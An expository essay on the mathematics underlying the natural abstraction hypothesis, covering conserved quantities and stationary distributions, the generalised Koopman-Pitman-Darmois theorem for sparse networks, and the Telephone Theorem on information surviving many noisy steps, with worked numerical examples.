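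A stationary distribution is ergodic if every conserved function has a single value with probability 1. The chain has two ergodic distributions, one for each pair, and all its other stationary distributions are mixtures of them with weights w and 1 − w. *Sufficient Statistics and Extreme Points* (Dynkin, 1978) uses sufficient statistics to prove a general theorem about when such mixtures are unique. *Sufficient Statistics* quotes the probabilist Olav Kallenberg, who calls Dynkin's paper an elegant study of how ergodic decompositions and sufficient statistics are related. *A category-theoretic proof of the ergodic decomposition theorem* (Moss and Perrone, 2022) proves that stationary distributions are mixtures of ergodic ones for both deterministic and noisy dynamics.

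### Stationary distributions and the distant future

Link 2 of the argument for natural abstractions is about forecasting the distant future, while Farrell's theorem is about identifying a stationary distribution. In the four-state chain, these are equivalent. After ten steps, the probability of being in A is 0.667 to three decimal places whether the chain started in A or B, so the forecast depends only on which pair the chain started in.

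But suppose that A always moves to B and B always moves to A. The pair is still the only conserved quantity, and it is still sufficient for w. Yet someone who knows that the chain is in A now also knows that it will be in A after a million steps and in B one step later, which can't be worked out from the conserved quantity alone. Conserved quantities are sufficient for the distant future only if the dynamics also have a property physicists call mixing, which means that among states with the same conserved values, the starting state eventually stops affecting the probabilities of later states.

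Farrell also found that the theorem can fail when there is more than one rule. In the example, the state is a pair of numbers. One rule copies the first number over the second, and the other copies the second over the first. Applied to (3, 7), they give (3, 3) and (7, 7), so a function that both rules leave unchanged must have the same value at all three points. The same argument applies to every pair, so every conserved quantity is constant. But any distribution over pairs of equal numbers is stationary under both rules, and a constant cannot be used to tell these distributions apart.

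The theorem does hold for a countable set of rules if the rules are reversible and the set includes all their combinations and inverses, or if any two of the rules give the same result in either order. For other countable sets, it holds if functions that are conserved except on a set of states with probability zero also count as conserved. In the example, the common value of the two numbers then counts as conserved.

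### What the theorem leaves open

Farrell's theorem sets no limit on the number of conserved functions. If a chain has a million states and never leaves the one it starts in, every function of the state is conserved, and the smallest sufficient statistic is the state itself. The claim that summaries are small therefore needs separate support.

Nor does the theorem produce an exponential distribution. Suppose that the energy is the only conserved quantity of a mechanical system. A stationary density must then have the form

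p(x) = m(E(x)),

where m can be any non-negative function that makes the total probability 1. The canonical choice is m(E) = exp(−βE)/Z. But m could equally well be constant between 3 and 4 units of energy and zero everywhere else, because nothing in the dynamics moves probability from one energy to another.

We can write the stationary distributions of the four-state chain in exponential form when w is strictly between 0 and 1, using a single feature that is 1 in the pair AB and 0 in CD. But a chain with a thousand closed groups would need 999 such features. This method again relies on allowing unlimited features, so we learn little about the chain from it.

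### From a fixed total to an exponential

If the total energy of a system is known exactly, the usual choice is the microcanonical distribution, which spreads probability evenly over the states with that energy (a level set of the energy) and gives all other states zero probability. This distribution is not canonical for any β, because a canonical distribution weights states by an exponential, which is never zero.

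The exponential appears in the distribution over states of a small part of the system. Suppose the part is in a state y with energy e, and the energies of the part and the rest add up to a conserved total E. The probability of y is proportional to the number of states in which the rest has energy E − e. Let S(E) be the logarithm of the number of states in which the rest has energy E. If e is small compared with E, then S(E − e) ≈ S(E) − βe, where β is the slope of S at E, so the probability of y is approximately proportional to exp(−βe). The rest is so large that exchanging energy with the part hardly changes β.

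A sphere makes the approximation exact enough to measure. Take n velocity components of molecules with equal mass, in units where the sum of their squares is n. If the kinetic energy is fixed and all states with that energy are equally likely, the list of components is a random point on a sphere of radius √n in n dimensions. For k of these components with r as the sum of their squares, the density is proportional to

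(1 − r/n)^((n−k−2)/2).

As n grows with k fixed, this approaches exp(−r/2), the density of k independent normal variables with variance 1. The result is quite different for small n. With n = 3 and k = 1, for example, the exponent is zero, so a single component is spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73.

Diaconis and Freedman (1987), in *A dozen de Finetti-style results in search of a theory*, put a limit on the error. They used total variation distance, which measures the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Johnson, in *Entropy and a generalisation of "Poincaré's Observation"*, states their bound on the distance between the k components and k independent normals as

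2(k + 3) / (n − k − 3).

For n = 1,000,000 and k = 3, which is one molecule out of about 333,000, the bound is 12/999,994, or about 0.000012. Some statisticians define the distance as twice the largest difference in probability, but under either definition, the probability of any statement about that molecule's velocity changes by at most 0.000012. Expanding the exact density for large n gives a largest difference of about 0.9/n when k = 3, which is 0.0000009 here, well below the bound. Khokhlov later tightened this upper bound and proved a lower bound in *The uniform distribution on sphere in R^s* (2005).

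Once k is more than about a third of n, the bound is above 1 and so excludes nothing. This reflects a real difference between the distributions. The sum of squares of a million independent normal variables typically varies by about 0.14 per cent, but on the sphere it is fixed. When k equals n, the distance is at its maximum, because independent normals have zero probability of landing exactly on the sphere. The exponential form therefore describes small parts of an isolated system. For the whole system, it is a convenient substitute that gives nearly the right averages.

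Velocities are a special case because their energy is a sum of squares. Johnson extended the result to other energies that are sums of one term per component, such as x² + εx⁴ with ε positive, where no exact formula for the density is available. The total energy must still be the sum of the part's energy and the rest's. In a real material this holds only approximately, when interactions between the part and the rest contribute little to the total.

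### Totals that are sufficient at every size

The exponential form becomes exact if the system has no largest size. Lauritzen's *Examples of extreme point models in statistics* (1980) describes a result for discrete data that Per Martin-Löf published in 1974. It concerns an infinite sequence x₁, x₂, … and a feature T whose total, T(x₁) + … + T(xₙ), is sufficient for every n, with a specified distribution of the data given that total. For coin flips, the specified distribution would make all orders with the same number of heads equally likely. Such a sequence must be a mixture of independent draws from members of one exponential family with feature T, or from limits of such members.

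Requiring the statistic to be a total, and specifying the distribution of the details given that total, rules out the trick of packing many whole numbers into one. These conditions also imply that the joint distribution is a mixture of distributions under which the variables are independent, whereas independence is a premise of the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem.

The condition has to hold at every size. Two coin flips that always produce exactly one head, with both orders equally likely, satisfy it for n = 2, but they are not a mixture of independent flips. In such a mixture, a head on the first flip never makes a head on the second less likely, whereas here it makes a second head impossible. The pair is a microcanonical system in which neither flip is large enough to serve as a reservoir for the other.

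In these results, sufficiency amounts to treating all the details with the same total alike, which is already a kind of symmetry.

### Dynamics that do not explore the level set

The microcanonical distribution correctly describes long-run behavior only if the dynamics are ergodic on the level set, so that a typical path spends time in each region in proportion to its size. In terms of Farrell's theorem, this means no further conserved function divides the level set into separate regions. If one does, the energy alone is not sufficient.

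Physicists once thought this was rarely a problem. According to *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024), Enrico Fermi's work in 1923 persuaded most physicists that a system with no smooth conserved quantities other than energy would be ergodic. But the conserved functions in Farrell's theorem need not be smooth. A function that is 1 on a complicated set of starting points and 0 elsewhere also counts, if no path enters or leaves that set.

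In 1955 Fermi, John Pasta and Stanislaw Ulam reported one of the first computer experiments in physics, which Mary Tsingou had programmed on the MANIAC at Los Alamos. They simulated a row of particles joined by springs. With linear springs, the motion is a sum of independent waves, called normal modes, and the energy of each mode is constant. The researchers added a weak nonlinear force, put all the energy into the slowest mode, and expected it to spread evenly across the modes. Instead, a few modes exchanged the energy among themselves, and then almost all of it returned to the slowest one.

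*Thermalization, Chaos and Hydrodynamics in Classical Hamiltonian Systems* (2023) lists several proposed explanations. The energy may have been below a threshold for chaos, the run may have been too short, or stable local vibrations may have delayed the spreading. *Thermalization of Classical Weakly Nonintegrable Many-Body Systems* (2022) explains why an early idea fails, namely that this was the return every bounded mechanical system eventually makes. The waiting time for such a return grows exponentially with the number of particles, whereas the observed return times grow only as a power of that number. The same paper cites an estimate that the original system would take 10^14 of the model's time units to reach equilibrium, which nobody has yet seen it do from the original starting point. *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou problem after 70 years* (2026) continues the search for general laws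 of how such systems equilibrate.

This matters for natural abstractions because every forecast covers a limited period. If the distribution of energy among the modes takes 10^14 units of time to even out, then any summary used to forecast over a shorter period should include it, even if it is not exactly conserved. Total energy alone would be the right summary only for forecasts much further ahead.

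In integrable systems the extra conserved quantities never fade. Such a system has as many independent conserved quantities as it has positions to track. One example is the row with linear springs. Another is a row of equal balls that collide head-on. When balls moving at 3 and 5 metres per second collide, they exchange speeds. Collisions change which ball has which speed but leave the list of speeds the same, so n balls have n conserved numbers. Collisions at an angle, as in the gas, do change the list.

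For integrable systems, physicists replace the canonical distribution with a generalised Gibbs ensemble,

p(x) = exp(−λ₁I₁(x) − … − λₙIₙ(x)) / Z,

which has one coefficient for each conserved quantity Iⱼ. This is still an exponential family, and it has the maximum entropy for the given averages of the Iⱼ. But the number of features grows with the size of the system. The links from conservation to sufficiency and to the exponential form can therefore all hold while the summary is nowhere near small.

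### Entropy under exact mechanics

Even when the dynamics do mix, the full distribution over states does not approach the one with maximum entropy. Exact mechanics is reversible and, by Liouville's theorem, preserves volume in the space of positions and velocities, so it moves probability around without spreading it over a larger volume. With finitely many states, a reversible rule permutes the states, which only reorders their probabilities, so the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, cannot change. If two of eight states have probability 1/2 each, the entropy stays at 1 bit, although the maximum is 3 bits.

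This quantity is called the fine-grained entropy because it uses the full description of the state. The entropy of a coarser description can change even while the fine-grained entropy stays constant. For example, suppose 1,000 bits are arranged in a ring, where ten neighbouring bits are known to be 0 and the other 990 are fair coin flips. At each step the whole ring turns by one place. Its fine-grained entropy is always 990 bits. An observer sees only a window ten places wide, which at first shows the ten known bits. The window's entropy starts at 0 and reaches its maximum of 10 bits after ten steps, when the known bits have all moved out of view and random bits have replaced them. After 1,000 steps the known bits are all back in the window, and its entropy is 0 again. In a gas, the corresponding return would take far longer than anyone could wait.

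Noise can raise the fine-grained entropy itself. If a bit is known to be 0 and flips with probability 0.1 at each step, its entropy is 0.47 bits after one step, 0.68 after two and 0.99 after ten. But noise can also lower ordinary entropy. If the four-state chain starts in A or B with equal probability, its entropy falls from 1 bit toward 0.92 bits as the chain approaches its stationary probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The entropy relative to a stationary distribution h, −Σ p log(p/h), never falls. The base distribution in a claim that noise leads to maximum entropy must therefore come from the dynamics, and it is uniform only if the noise leaves a uniform distribution unchanged.

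## 2021: sufficient statistics in networks of local interactions

The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, but the parts of a physical system are rarely independent or alike. In a turning gear, for example, neighbouring atoms pull on each other, and atoms at the rim move faster than those near the axle. However, interactions in such systems are local, meaning that each part interacts directly with only a few others and affects the rest through them. In July 2021 Wentworth published the generalised Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem (gKPD), which replaces independence with this weaker condition.

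He describes the interactions with a Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows run into each variable from the variables it directly depends on, called its parents. The arrows never form a loop. Given the unknown Θ, the joint distribution is a product with one factor for each variable:

P[X | Θ] = ∏ P[Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ, Θ].

Independent variables have no arrows between them. In a Markov chain, each variable's only parent is the one before it. A net is sparse if every variable has few direct connections.

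### A series with two local sums

Let X_t be the difference between a room's temperature at hour t and its usual value. Suppose a fraction θ of the difference carries over from each hour to the next, and a random disturbance is added:

X_t = θX_{t−1} + ε_t,

where the ε_t are independent normal variables with variance 1. Statisticians call this an autoregressive series. Its readings depend on one another, so the classical theorem doesn't apply. Given the starting value x₀, the logarithm of the density is a constant minus half the sum of (x_t − θx_{t−1})², which expands to

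−½ Σx_t² + θ Σx_t x_{t−1} − ½θ² Σx²_{t−1}.

The data provide information about θ only through the sums A = Σx_t x_{t−1} and B = Σx²_{t−1}. These two numbers are sufficient however long the series is, and each term in them involves at most two neighbouring hours. For example, the series 2, 1, 2, 0, −1 and 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 both have A = 4 and B = 9, so they lead to the same conclusions about θ, with a best estimate of A/B, or about 0.44. The model is an exponential family with coefficients θ and −½θ², so it needs two features for a single parameter.

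Suppose someone opens a window during one known hour, and the disturbance in that hour follows a Cauchy distribution instead. That hour's factor is 1/(π(1 + (x_t − θx_{t−1})²)), which doesn't fit the exponential pattern. Four numbers can still form a sufficient summary: the two sums over the other hours, and the readings x_t and x_{t−1}.

### The theorem and its proof

gKPD shows that every small summary of a sparse net works much like this. Suppose the variables are continuous and a statistic G(X), made up of D numbers, keeps all the information in X about Θ. Then the distribution has the form

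P[X | Θ] = (1/Z(Θ)) exp(f(Θ)·Σgᵢ) h(X) ∏qᵢ.

The sum runs over all variables outside a set E of exceptions, and the product of the qᵢ runs over the variables in E. Each gᵢ is a list of at most D features that depend only on Xᵢ and its parents. Each qᵢ depends only on Xᵢ, its parents and Θ, and it may depend on Θ in any way. The factor h(X) doesn't involve Θ.

The proof begins with the posterior, which one can compute from any sufficient statistic, and so from G(X). Wentworth compares each value θ with a fixed reference value θ₀. By Bayes's rule,

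log [P(θ | x) / P(θ₀ | x)] = log [P(x | θ) / P(x | θ₀)] + log [P(θ) / P(θ₀)].

The last term doesn't involve the data, so subtracting it leaves a quantity that one can still compute from G(x). The net's product then becomes a sum,

F(G(x)) = Σφᵢ, where φᵢ = log [P(xᵢ | parents, θ) / P(xᵢ | parents, θ₀)].

Each φᵢ is a long list with one entry for every possible θ. The equation requires a sum of many local terms to be computable from only D numbers. Wentworth works out the implications in a companion post, *The Additive Summary Equation*.

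A small change in one variable shifts the list F(G(x)) in some direction. Every such shift acts through the D numbers in G, so at any given state there are at most D independent directions, even with a million variables. Let x* be a state where the number of independent directions is largest, and let B be a set of at most D variables whose shifts at x* span all of these directions.

Because interactions are local, the shift caused by a variable in B depends only on that variable and its Markov blanket, which in a Bayes net consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Fixing the variables in B and their Markov blankets at their values in x* therefore keeps the shifts from B the same however the remaining variables change. No new independent direction can appear, because the total would then exceed the maximum.

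So while the frozen variables are held constant, the whole sum can vary in at most D fixed directions, and D coordinates are enough to specify its value. Each coordinate is a sum of local terms, which are the features gᵢ. The argument does not restrict terms that involve a frozen variable, so those terms are the exceptions.

Wentworth's own formula is slightly stronger because it sets each exceptional factor qᵢ equal to the original P[Xᵢ | parents, Θ]. This is correct for independent variables but can fail in a network. One example is a chain with density proportional to exp(−Σxᵢ² + θΣxᵢxᵢ₊₁), with θ between −1 and 1. The sum of neighbouring products is sufficient, so D = 1. But the conditional density of each variable given the one before it also contains squared terms, whose coefficients depend on θ in a different way. These terms cancel when all the conditional densities are multiplied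 together. Separating out the exceptions leaves an uncancelled term at the boundary, so the qᵢ have to be adjusted to absorb it.

### How many exceptions there can be

When the variables are independent, each term involves only one of them, so there are at most D exceptions. Wentworth gives the example of scientists who estimate some physical constants from many different experiments. If ten numbers summarise all the information about the constants from 1,000 experiments, at least 990 must have exponential form, though each may have its own features.

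In a network, the exceptions occur in groups of neighbouring variables. If each variable's blanket contains at most k others, Wentworth puts the maximum number of exceptions at about k²D. His example is a circuit of NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1 and are enough to build any digital computer. If each gate has two inputs and feeds two other gates, each with one further input, then k = 6 and the limit is about 36D.

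A direct count lowers the figure to at most 15D exceptions, because a gate and its blanket make seven variables, which feed at most eight gates outside that group. If ten numbers summarise a circuit of a million gates, there are at most 150 exceptions. The theorem is about continuous variables, so this applies to something like noisy voltages in the circuit, not to ideal zeros and ones.

The theorem is empty if one variable is directly connected to everything. Suppose a thousand sensors all respond directly to the same fluctuating supply voltage, which is also a variable in the net. The voltage is in every sensor's blanket and every sensor's term, so freezing it makes every term an exception.

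If the variables are independent draws from one distribution, swapping an exception with an ordinary variable leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so by symmetry the exception must have exponential form too. The argument needs only one ordinary variable, so it works for any single sample size n larger than D.

This limits when a summary can grow slowly with the data, as Diaconis suggested it might. For independent draws from one distribution, an exact summary cannot keep growing slowly, because as soon as it is smaller than the data, the family must be exponential with at most D features, and D totals are then enough for any larger sample. Slow growth is possible when the measurements are of different things, as in Wentworth's example of someone measuring a car's wheels, axle, gears and cylinders. Some measurements provide a new kind of information and add a number to the summary, but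 this happens less and less often.

### What the theorem requires

gKPD takes the existence of a small summary as a premise, so it gives no reason to expect one. It also runs mainly in one direction. Given a distribution of the stated form with independent variables, one can build a summary from up to D totals and the values of up to D exceptions. That makes 2D numbers, whereas the theorem started from D. *The Additive Summary Equation* claims that for independent variables a more careful argument closes this gap, by showing that the features and exceptions together number at most D. Wentworth leaves the proof as an exercise. In a network the summary may have to be larger still, because whole neighbourhoods can be exceptions.

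The proof assumes differentiable functions, which excludes packing many readings into one number. Wentworth also notes that counting directions is only a local test. Even with at most D directions at every state, the local summaries may not combine into one that works everywhere. As in the classical theorem, X must also have the same possible values for every θ, a condition that Wentworth's statement omits.

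Lang, Chan and Jenner wrote a formal proof of the theorem for their 2023 review, *Natural Abstractions*, though they say that some regularity conditions still need clarifying. They also extended the theorem to Markov random fields, which are networks whose links have no direction. The joint density of such a network is a product of factors, one for each group of variables that are all directly linked to one another. Undirected links suit physics, where two particles act on each other and neither is naturally the parent.

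The review is more doubtful about what the theorem contributes to natural abstractions. Wentworth told its authors that the theorem's relevance was unclear, after he found an error in the argument he had hoped would connect it to natural abstractions.

### When a summary is only nearly sufficient

The summaries people actually use are approximate, so they don't exactly meet the theorem's assumptions. Wentworth wrote that the proof's methods are "smooth", so small violations of the assumptions should produce only small violations of the conclusions. A nearly sufficient summary would then imply a distribution close to an exponential family, but the Cauchy distribution is a counterexample.

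An exact summary of n independent Cauchy readings with an unknown centre m has to keep all of them. But when n is large, the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of m that makes the readings most probable, is nearly sufficient by itself. The statistician Lucien Le Cam developed a theory of this asymptotic sufficiency in the 1950s. In his theory, it means that the estimate is exactly sufficient for another family of distributions, and that for m in any bounded range, the total variation distance between the two families shrinks to zero as n grows.

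One can also measure the loss using Fisher information, which describes how precisely data can determine a parameter. In large samples, the estimate loses about as much information as 2.5 readings contain, regardless of n. For 10,000 readings, that is 0.025 per cent of the total.

Yet the Cauchy distributions are far from being a one-feature exponential family. In such a family, the log ratio log [p(x | θ) / p(x | θ₀)] is a linear function of the feature for every θ, so the log ratios for any two values of θ lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. The table compares the log ratios for centres of 5 and −5, both relative to a centre of 0.

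| Reading x | Log ratio for centre 5 | Log ratio for centre −5 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | −1.36 | 3.26 |
| 0 | −3.26 | −3.26 |
| 5 | 3.26 | −1.36 |

The three points form a triangle. Collecting more readings makes the estimate closer to sufficient but doesn't change the distribution of each reading, so the triangle stays the same.

The remark fails because x* in the proof can be any state, however improbable. Suppose half the readings are exactly −5 and the other half exactly 5. The likelihood curve then has two equal peaks, near −4.9 and 4.9, and a single number describes it poorly. An exact summary must handle even this sample, but a summary can fail on it and still be nearly sufficient, because samples like it almost never occur. Wentworth's remark might still hold under the stricter premise that the summary closely reproduces the likelihood curve for every possible data set.

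A weaker, local statement does survive. The standard error of the estimate is about √(2/n), or 0.014 for 10,000 readings, so only a narrow range of centres remains plausible. Let m₀ be a point in that range and δ a small shift. The log ratio between the centres m₀ + δ and m₀ for the whole sample is approximately

δ Σs(xᵢ) − nδ²/4, where s(x) = 2(x − m₀) / (1 + (x − m₀)²).

This is the exponential form with s as its only feature. But s depends on m₀, so a different part of the range needs a different feature.

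The local form also isn't specific to good summaries, because any sufficiently smooth family has it when there are many independent readings. If a gear's rotation speed is nearly sufficient for predicting its surroundings, an exponential approximation may work close to the actual speed, but one short list of features may not work at every speed.

### Is the theorem a weak obstruction?

*KPD is a weak obstruction* makes the different criticism that exact, compact summaries exist well outside exponential families. Its first argument is based on symmetry. If the order of the data doesn't matter, an agent can replace the data with power sums: the number of readings, their sum, the sum of their squares, and so on. For the data 3, 12, 4, 9 the first three power sums are 4, 28 and 250, and for 15, 4, 8 they are 3, 27 and 305. Adding the matching sums gives 7, 55 and 555 for the combined data, so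 the agent can discard the readings and keep running totals.

The theorem still applies to this argument. Determining n arbitrary readings up to order takes n power sums, so the full set of sums discards only the order. The post achieves compression by assuming that the inference needs only the first few sums. For independent draws from one distribution, that assumption holds only in exponential families.

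The post's second argument is stronger. Jaynes's method minimises the relative entropy of p from a base distribution q, subject to given averages. The post replaces relative entropy with a general f-divergence, which compares two distributions using the ratio of their densities at each point. According to *Why KL belongs to two divergence families* (Peyré, 2026), under smoothness assumptions, relative entropy is the only f-divergence, up to scale, that also measures how far a convex function lies above its tangent plane.

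Let φ be a convex function, and minimise Σq(x) φ(p(x)/q(x)) subject to fixed averages of the features T(x). Here x is the whole data set. Lagrange multipliers give

p(x) = q(x) ψ(λ₀ + λ·T(x)),

where ψ is the inverse of the slope of φ, and λ₀ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For relative entropy, ψ is an exponential. Other choices give other functions, including power laws. By the factorisation test T is sufficient for λ in every case, since λ₀ is determined by λ.

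The post's example is a sheet of carbon divided into cells of six atoms, each either carbon-12 or carbon-14. Measurements of the whole sheet show that a cell contains 1.5 carbon-12 atoms on average. Under the base distribution, all 64 arrangements of a cell are equally likely. Relative entropy gives a probability of 0.178 that a cell contains no carbon-12, while two other divergences give 0.40 and 0.34. All three models match the measured average and have the number of carbon-12 atoms as a sufficient statistic. An experiment that could tell the isotopes apart within a cell could decide between the models, but the post gives no general rule for predicting which divergence a system will follow.

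These models are examples of compact summaries outside exponential families, but they don't contradict gKPD, because they aren't sparse. Suppose T is a total, T(x₁) + … + T(xₙ), and the variables x₁ and x₂ have no direct link. Then the effect on log p of changing x₁ while holding the others fixed cannot depend on x₂. But changing x₁ changes the total, and the resulting change in log ψ depends on the total's starting value, and so on x₂, unless log ψ is linear, which makes ψ an exponential. So if q factorises over a sparse network and p must do so too, ψ must be an exponential, because any other ψ makes every variable interact directly with every other.

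Such all-to-all dependence can come from a shared hidden cause. For example, drawing a random width once, then drawing independent normal readings with that width, can produce the joint Cauchy density whose sum of squares is sufficient. De Finetti's theorem, as *De Finetti + Sanov = Bayes* (2025) summarises it, applies to sequences that can continue indefinitely and whose joint probabilities don't depend on order. It represents any such sequence as a random mixture of independent draws. Under Martin-Löf's conditions on the total, those draws all come from one exponential family or its limits.

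This conclusion need not hold for a non-exponential model of a fixed number of variables, such as the pair of coin flips that always shows exactly one head. In a large system with local interactions, though, a non-exponential dependence on a total may mean that the network is missing a shared variable, such as a fluctuating temperature.

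## 2021: the Telephone Theorem on information passed through many steps

gKPD starts from a small summary and works out the form of the distribution. The Telephone Theorem, which Wentworth published a month later, is about which information gets far enough to be in a summary at all. By the end of the children's game, the wording of the message is usually gone, but the last player may still be able to guess its length, because each player passes on the length fairly reliably. A heading in *The Telephone Theorem* gives the moral as "Information Not Perfectly Conserved Is Completely Lost". The theorem behind this slogan is correct, but the slogan itself is only roughly true.

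Wentworth described how he found the result in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a progress report from later in 2021. He had hoped to compute abstractions by treating chaotic systems as approximately linear, but gave up because he could not tell from any small region of a system's behaviour what chaos would erase. He then proved that two variables contain exactly the same information about a third only if some quantity is equal in both. He set this result aside because he wanted results about noisy systems and the proof seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he noticed that information about the centre falls from each blanket to the next and so must approach a limit. Near the limit, successive blankets contain almost the same information about the centre, which nearly meets the condition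 of his earlier result.

### Distance as a series of blankets

Let M₀ be the part of the world we want to know about, M₁ the variables on a blanket around it, M₂ those on a larger blanket, and so on. A blanket must include everything that crosses it. For example, the blanket around a box closed from noon to one o'clock includes the walls throughout that hour and the contents at noon and at one. The sequence M₀, M₁, M₂, … is a Markov chain because all influence from M₀ must cross every blanket.

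One of Wentworth's examples is a person who estimates a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. The layers of air in between are the blankets. Random air currents lose information about the toaster's temperature. The air also cools with distance, but this alone loses no information, because someone who knows how quickly it cools can correct for it. The quantity that carries the toaster's temperature can therefore differ from layer to layer, and the theorem allows for this by using a separate function fₙ for each blanket.

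Starlight crosses a great many Markov blankets in nearly empty space and loses very little information at each, though it seems to reach us in one step.

The data processing inequality implies that later blankets cannot regain lost information. This holds even in conversation, where a listener who misses a word can ask for it again and people rediscover ideas they had forgotten. The blanket also includes the speaker's memory, so a word the listener missed is still in the blanket. Information is lost only once every copy is gone, along with everything that could be used to reconstruct it.

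### From falling information to an equality

By the data processing inequality,

I(M₀;M₁) ≥ I(M₀;M₂) ≥ I(M₀;M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

A sequence of finite numbers that never rises and cannot go below zero must converge. The two ways of splitting information that proved the inequality also give the loss at each step:

I(M₀;Mₙ) − I(M₀;Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀;Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁).

The right side is the information the inner blanket gives about M₀ when the outer blanket is already known. It goes to zero because the sequence converges.

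Suppose first that some step loses exactly nothing. Then for someone who knows either of the two blankets, the other adds nothing about M₀. Let a and b be values of Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ that can occur together. Someone who knows both has the same posterior for M₀ as someone who knows only a, and also the same posterior as someone who knows only b. So

P(M₀ | Mₙ = a) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁ = b)

for every such pair. If fₙ(Mₙ) stands for the posterior given Mₙ, this becomes

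fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

Wentworth calls an equality of this kind a deterministic constraint. The posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic, so fₙ keeps all the information in Mₙ about M₀ and discards the rest. Any one-to-one relabelling of the posterior works equally well. Conversely, if two blankets share a quantity exactly, and M₀ depends on each only through that quantity, then the step between them loses no information about M₀.

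For example, suppose players confuse "dish" with "fish" and "cat" with "hat", but never confuse words from different pairs. Either "dish" or "fish" can come just before "fish". If the step loses nothing, both must give the same posterior over the first word as the "fish" that follows, and so the same posterior as each other. The only information that such a step can conserve exactly is which pair the word belongs to. If a player also has a tiny chance of hearing "fish" as "hat", all four words are linked, and no information about the first word can pass through exactly. With noise, information can be conserved exactly only if some transitions are impossible.

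### Two proofs of convergence

Most noisy chains lose a little at every step forever, so the equality is never exact. Lang, Chan and Jenner supplied a formal version that covers this case. For any Markov chain whose variables are discrete or have densities, there are functions f₁, f₂, … such that

- P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ)) for every n;
- fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to some random variable f∞.

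Convergence in probability means the probability that fₙ(Mₙ) differs from f∞ by more than any fixed tolerance goes to zero. The posterior is again one valid choice of fₙ.

The proof compares blanket n with every later blanket m, not just the next one, because many small changes can add up to a large one. Once n is large, I(M₀;Mₙ) and I(M₀;Mₘ) are both close to the same limit, so the total loss between them is small however far away m is. This loss equals the average relative entropy between the two posteriors. By Pinsker's inequality, if the loss is ε bits, the average total variation distance between the posteriors is at most √(ε ln 2 / 2). For example, a loss of 0.01 bits allows an average distance of at most 0.059.

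A shorter proof uses a standard theorem of probability. Pick an event A about M₀, such as "the first word was 'dish'". Because the sequence is a Markov chain,

P(A | Mₙ) = P(A | Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁, Mₙ₊₂, …).

As n grows, the list on the right loses members, and each new posterior is an average of the earlier posteriors that could have led to it. Probabilists call such a sequence a backward martingale. By Lévy's downward theorem, it converges with probability 1 to the probability of A given the tail events. An event is a tail event, such as "players say 'fish' infinitely often", if an observer could determine whether it happened from the blankets beyond n, however large n is.

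This route gives a stronger kind of convergence and identifies the limit. The information about M₀ that survives at a distance is the information that the tail events reveal. This route also covers the case where every player passes on a real number exactly. The mutual information is then infinite at every step, so the argument from falling information does not apply.

### Two noisy bits

Let M₀ be a fair bit that flips with probability pₖ at step k. The probability that it differs from its starting value after n steps is

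qₙ = ½ [1 − (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂) … (1 − 2pₙ)].

The information left is 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability qₙ. The table compares a chain whose flip probability stays at 1 per cent with one whose flip probability starts at 10 per cent and halves at each step.

| Steps | Bits left, 1% at every step | Bits left, 10% halving each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.919 | 0.531 |
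| 10 | 0.559 | 0.332 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.331 |
| 1,000 | less than 10^-17 | 0.331 |

The first chain fits the slogan, since no information survives in the limit even though each step is 99 per cent reliable. The second chain is less reliable at first and never conserves the bit exactly, but about a third of a bit of information survives forever. The expected number of flips over the infinite chain is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.2, so with probability 1 the bit flips only finitely often and then settles. The tail events reveal this final value, which matches the original with probability 0.825.

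The second chain also shows how easily one can misread the theorem. In a comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth stated it as an equality between fₙ(Mₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) "with probability 1 in the limit". In this chain, the posteriors at neighbouring steps are never equal, but the difference between them shrinks to zero. Someone who sees a 1 after one step gives a probability of 0.9 that the bit started as 1. After two steps the probability is 0.86, after three it is 0.842, and it keeps falling toward 0.825. Wentworth's wording is naturally read as saying that the two sides are equal more and more often. Lang, Chan and Jenner suspected that many readers had missed this distinction, especially those who knew the theorem only from summaries.

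In a part of the original post that he called the big loophole, Wentworth suggested that an approximate constraint works as long as the approximation keeps improving and becomes perfect in the limit. That condition is too weak. Suppose the probability that a bit flips at step k is 0.1/k. Each step is more reliable than the last, and the reliability approaches 100 per cent. But the sum of the flip probabilities, 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.033 + …, grows without limit, so the bit never settles. About 0.034 bits of information are left after 1,000 steps, 0.002 after a million, and none in the limit. If the flip probabilities are all below one half, some information survives if and only if their sum is finite.

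The slogan is accurate for a finite chain that follows the same noisy rule at every step. Such a chain eventually enters a closed group of states and never leaves. The only information that survives is which group it entered and, if the group has a fixed cycle, its position in that cycle. Every later step preserves both exactly. In the four-state chain from 1962, for example, the surviving information is which pair the chain started in.

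### A family of copied strings

Wentworth's example of the loophole is a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match its length and throws the original away. They then cut two pieces to match each of those, and so on, so layer n has 2ⁿ strings. Every cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

No string's length is conserved, but the average length of a layer nearly is. Layer k contains 2ᵏ new errors, so they shift the average by a random amount with variance σ²/2ᵏ. Adding up the layers gives a total variance of

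σ²/2 + σ²/4 + … + σ²/2ⁿ = σ² (1 − 1/2ⁿ).

The average of layer n is therefore like a single measurement of the original string with an error of σ√(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which approaches σ as n grows. The average is sufficient because the errors are normal and every string in a layer is related to the original and to the other strings in the same way. The table gives typical errors (standard deviations) for σ = 1 centimetre.

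| Layer | Strings | Error of one string (cm) | Error of the average (cm) | Shift from the previous average (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.866 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 32 | 2.24 | 0.984 | 0.177 |
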